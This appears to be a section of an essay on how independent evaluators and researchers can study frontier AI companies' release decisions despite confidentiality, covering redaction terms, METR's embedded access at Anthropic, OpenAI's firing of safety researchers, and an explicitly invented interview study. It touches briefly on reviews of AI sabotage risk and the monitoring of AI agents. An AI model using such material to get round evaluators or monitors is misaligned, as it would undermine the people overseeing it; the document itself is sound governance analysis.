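A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a sentence before sending the draft. METR acknowledged similar pressures on its industry report, although the companies had no right to approve it. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell how the report would have looked if one had objected strongly.

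Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They concluded that examples missing from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell outsiders this without revealing the examples. Readers would not have learned it from a redacted report alone, but they have to trust the evaluators' reading of examples they can't see.

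METR had much deeper access for the November review. It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk from a related METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says these included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. The lack of redactions in the spring is therefore weaker evidence of openness than it appears, because METR had seen less at that point that Anthropic would want to redact.

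### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It explained that some information relevant to safety was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the contents.

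Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, says that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would work well for drawing out release judgements. An embedded interviewer could speak to a reviewer on the day of a decision and check the reviewer's account against the logs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, likewise list interviews, questionnaires, meetings and messaging channels as ways for evaluators to gather information. In their September proposal, they call for continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every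 quarter, and a route for taking unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. They suggest that developers could protect intellectual property by supervising evaluators' work, limiting what evaluators take off site, and requiring a cooling-off period before evaluators join a competitor.

The proposal concentrates on monitoring of AI agents, their permissions and model alignment, though later assessments are meant to go further. An evaluator could not learn from any one of these alone why a manager accepted a tester's doubts about one model and dismissed them about another. Supervision could also make interviews less candid. In the OpenAI pilot, the company had someone accompany both researchers on site. That may be reasonable for inspecting code, but a tester is unlikely to criticise a launch in front of an escort.

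OpenAI received a full 61-page report from that pilot, while the public received a broad summary that did not indicate what OpenAI had cut. METR and Redwood expected more transparency next time. If a study of release decisions accepted the same terms, readers could not tell whether the developer had removed passages in which its staff disagreed with it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who talk to evaluators also need to know exactly what they may share. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

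The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

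Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still pass on something that company policy does not allow. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared and what the policies allowed to judge whether OpenAI acted fairly.

Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the case has a reason to say less to an interviewer in a later study, even one whom the company invited. Before any interview, the company should state in writing which subjects staff may discuss, with whom and through which channel, because general assurances that they may speak freely would not be enough.

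### Speaking without the employer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for opinions that don't depend on secrets. Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Participants gave verbal consent, were anonymous by default, and could skip questions and review their quotations before publication.

The researchers asked whether companies would release AI systems able to contribute meaningfully to AI research. In 12 of the 25 interviews, participants mentioned a company's wish to keep its advantage over competitors as a reason not to, and in 10 they mentioned limited computing power. In 10 interviews, participants mentioned pressure to earn money and attract investors as a reason to release. Such reasons are easy to miss in safety policies. But the participants were predicting what companies would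 do, and the interviews don't show how much any of these reasons counted in a real decision.

The article's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, while its results put the figure at half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. The two figures may count different things, but readers can't check because the transcripts are private.

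Studies of people are also hard to arrange for more ordinary reasons. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics, who said they mainly lacked time, funding and access to participants. Many also described tensions with mentors and institutions. Technical researchers tended to value research on people less than others did. Many of the experts whose judgement a developer would want to elicit are technical, and an engineer who doubts that interviews produce evidence may not put much effort into one. Around 71 per cent of those surveyed worked in academia, so the results reflect outsiders' difficulties more than those of a company studying its own staff.

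Journalists can publish what neither side of a dispute would announce. In a story NDTV carried, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open, and another described disputes over information that was both valuable intellectual property and relevant to risk. The reporters can weigh these people's motives, but readers don't know which side they were on. Anonymous sources are also more useful for facts and documents than for tacit judgement, because they can't pass on what they can't put into words.

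People who have left a company can speak under their own names. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. Robinson argued that the companies were not being nearly careful enough and that they needed to change their culture, in addition to any new rules and laws. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of the statement. Robinson was well placed to know how reasons were chosen for a system card and which were left out. The quoted passage gives a general verdict and doesn't describe a particular release, perhaps because Robinson still had confidentiality duties. Someone who resigns in protest may also remember the warnings better than the reassurances.

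A chief executive has more freedom to give details. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October, in a reply that Mowshowitz published, that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei said that releasing at once would have been "much more economically rational". The account was part of a defence against a critic, and Mowshowitz thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several of the examples Amodei listed. The account also does not explain how Anthropic decided that the safeguards were strong enough in June and not in April, which is the judgement that an elicitation study would most want.

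### Designs that expose less

An expert can complete a repertory grid without telling the interviewer which releases it compares. The expert writes the names on a card, assigns each a letter and keeps the card, so the conversation refers only to A, B and C. The interviewer can still learn that the expert separates launches the company could reverse in a day from those it could not, which may be the most useful result.

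The ratings can still reveal which releases the expert rated. Release B in the invented grid resembled the GPT-4o update, so if the expert worked at OpenAI, anyone who had read the company's account of that update would guess what B was. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the constructs and the matching scores between them while withholding the ratings. They also learn less from the interview, because the expert can give only a vague answer to a question such as "what was wrong with B?"

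Invented cases protect confidential information better. An analyst can write the descriptions for policy capturing from public system cards, so they contain no secrets, and the expert only has to give a verdict on each. One description might still resemble an unannounced product, so the instructions should let everyone skip a few cases without giving a reason. But because the analyst supplies the facts, the method can't show whether reviewers would have noticed them in a real model.

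Drawing out experts' unstated judgements requires discussing real launches, and an interviewer employed by the company can do so with the names and logs in view. But the company can usually read the interviewer's notes, and participants know it. It could choose an interviewer from outside the reviewers' chain of command and promise in writing not to use the notes in appraisals or disciplinary cases, though some people will still hold back.

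A report can have a public version and a fuller one for readers with permission to see more. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read the full text of a report whose public version lacked five passages. A study of people also needs two versions, but unlike in a review of a model, extra detail for insiders can expose the participants. A manager can recognise a reviewer from a turn of phrase, which the public usually can't. The company's version should therefore contain more about the models but no more about the participants.

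Finally, the parties can limit the company's review of a draft to redactions. METR said in the spring that it wanted to move to this arrangement and away from general vetoes. The proposal by Charnock and colleagues for embedded assessments would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, so a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and they would state whether a cut was material to their conclusions. How narrow the right is depends on the list of subjects that may be redacted, so the parties should agree on the list before anyone has seen the findings.

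### An invented study of eight reviewers

Suppose a university team wants to know how a developer's eleven release reviewers weigh testers' unease and what signs the reviewers look for. The study and its results are invented.

The team and the company sign an agreement before approaching anyone. The company has 14 days to redact the report, and may remove only unfixed security weaknesses, model architecture, unannounced products, customer data and legal advice. It may not veto the report or ask who said what. It also confirms in writing that reviewers may discuss past launches with the team and a named internal interviewer, and that it won't discipline anyone for what they say in those sessions.

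All eleven reviewers receive the same invitation and block out the same hours. Eight take part and the other three work as usual, so a manager looking at calendars can't tell who agreed. In the consent form, the research team explains that participants can skip questions, that they can withdraw until a stated date, that colleagues may still guess who said something, and that a court could order the team to hand over its notes. The form also lists the official channels for reporting a danger, because telling the research team would not count as a protected report under California law.

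In the first session, each reviewer completes a grid of eight past launches identified only by letters, then seals the card with the launches' names in an envelope. A week later, they judge 24 invented releases, with six repeated, which should take about 20 minutes at the pace of the doctors who judged heart-failure cases. In the last session, the internal interviewer goes over one real decision with each reviewer and checks it against company records. The interviewer passes on only the signs the reviewer noticed, after the reviewer has approved the wording.

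The fitted weights for testers' unease are 60, 55, 50, 45, 35, 30, 20 and 5, with an average of 37.5. The team publishes the average and not the individual weights. Suppose one reviewer later leaves the company and asks the team to delete their answers, and the team publishes a new average of 40 for the remaining seven. Anyone could then work out the missing weight:

8 × 37.5 − 7 × 40 = 20

This is why the consent form ends the right to withdraw before the team publishes anything.

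The team also wants to use twelve quotations. It removes roles and lengths of service, then asks a former reviewer to guess who said each one. The former reviewer knows all eight participants and has signed the same agreement. Random guessing would get 1.5 right on average, but the former reviewer gets five. The team paraphrases those five and asks the speakers to approve the new wording. A current colleague might still recognise others.

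| Material | Public report | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights | Yes | Yes |
| Signs that reviewers look for | In general terms | With the technical detail |
| Names of past launches | No | Only from the internal interviews, with the reviewer's consent |
| Quotations | The approved ones | The same ones |
| Individual grids and weights | No | No |

In five of the eight interviews, the reviewer had checked whether the team that trained the model had also written its tests. The company's checklist doesn't include this question, and the company can add it without revealing confidential information.

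The company asks the team to cut two passages. The first describes an unfixed way to bypass a safeguard, and the agreement lets the company remove that description. The second is a reviewer's remark that managers had set a launch date before the tests finished. The remark is embarrassing but belongs to none of the five categories, so the team keeps it. The published report replaces the description with a note saying that the company removed a security detail and that none of the findings depends on it.

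### Missing checks and missing people

Outsiders still can't check the coded launches. A reviewer could have misremembered a launch, or left out the one that caused the most trouble, and readers couldn't tell from the published results. A researcher under a non-disclosure agreement could do a partial check by opening each reviewer's envelope, picking two of that reviewer's eight launches at random and comparing the ratings with company records. If four reviewers had each badly misrated one launch, the chance of catching at least one misrating would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. The check would work only for ratings that records can confirm, such as how soon a fault appeared, and would reveal those launches to one more person.

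In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private assurance at all. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it depends on opaque judgement, and that companies don't yet make the kind of standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. On this view, a confidential review may leave the public trusting an evaluator's judgement instead of the company's. That is still better if the evaluator is independent, but it gives other researchers little to test or build on. Publishing the questions, the invented cases and the analysis would let them repeat the study elsewhere, even if the answers stayed private.

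People who don't take part are a harder problem. Field and colleagues interviewed about 14 per cent of those they invited. In the invented study, the three reviewers who declined could be those who objected most strongly to a recent launch.

Each route also attracts different people. Staff who agree to a study that their employer has approved may be unusually content or confident, while former employees who publish their reasons for leaving are mostly unhappy. If a reviewer in an approved study and a researcher who resigned in protest independently describe the same habit, such as fixing launch dates before the tests finish, their accounts together deserve more weight than either would alone.
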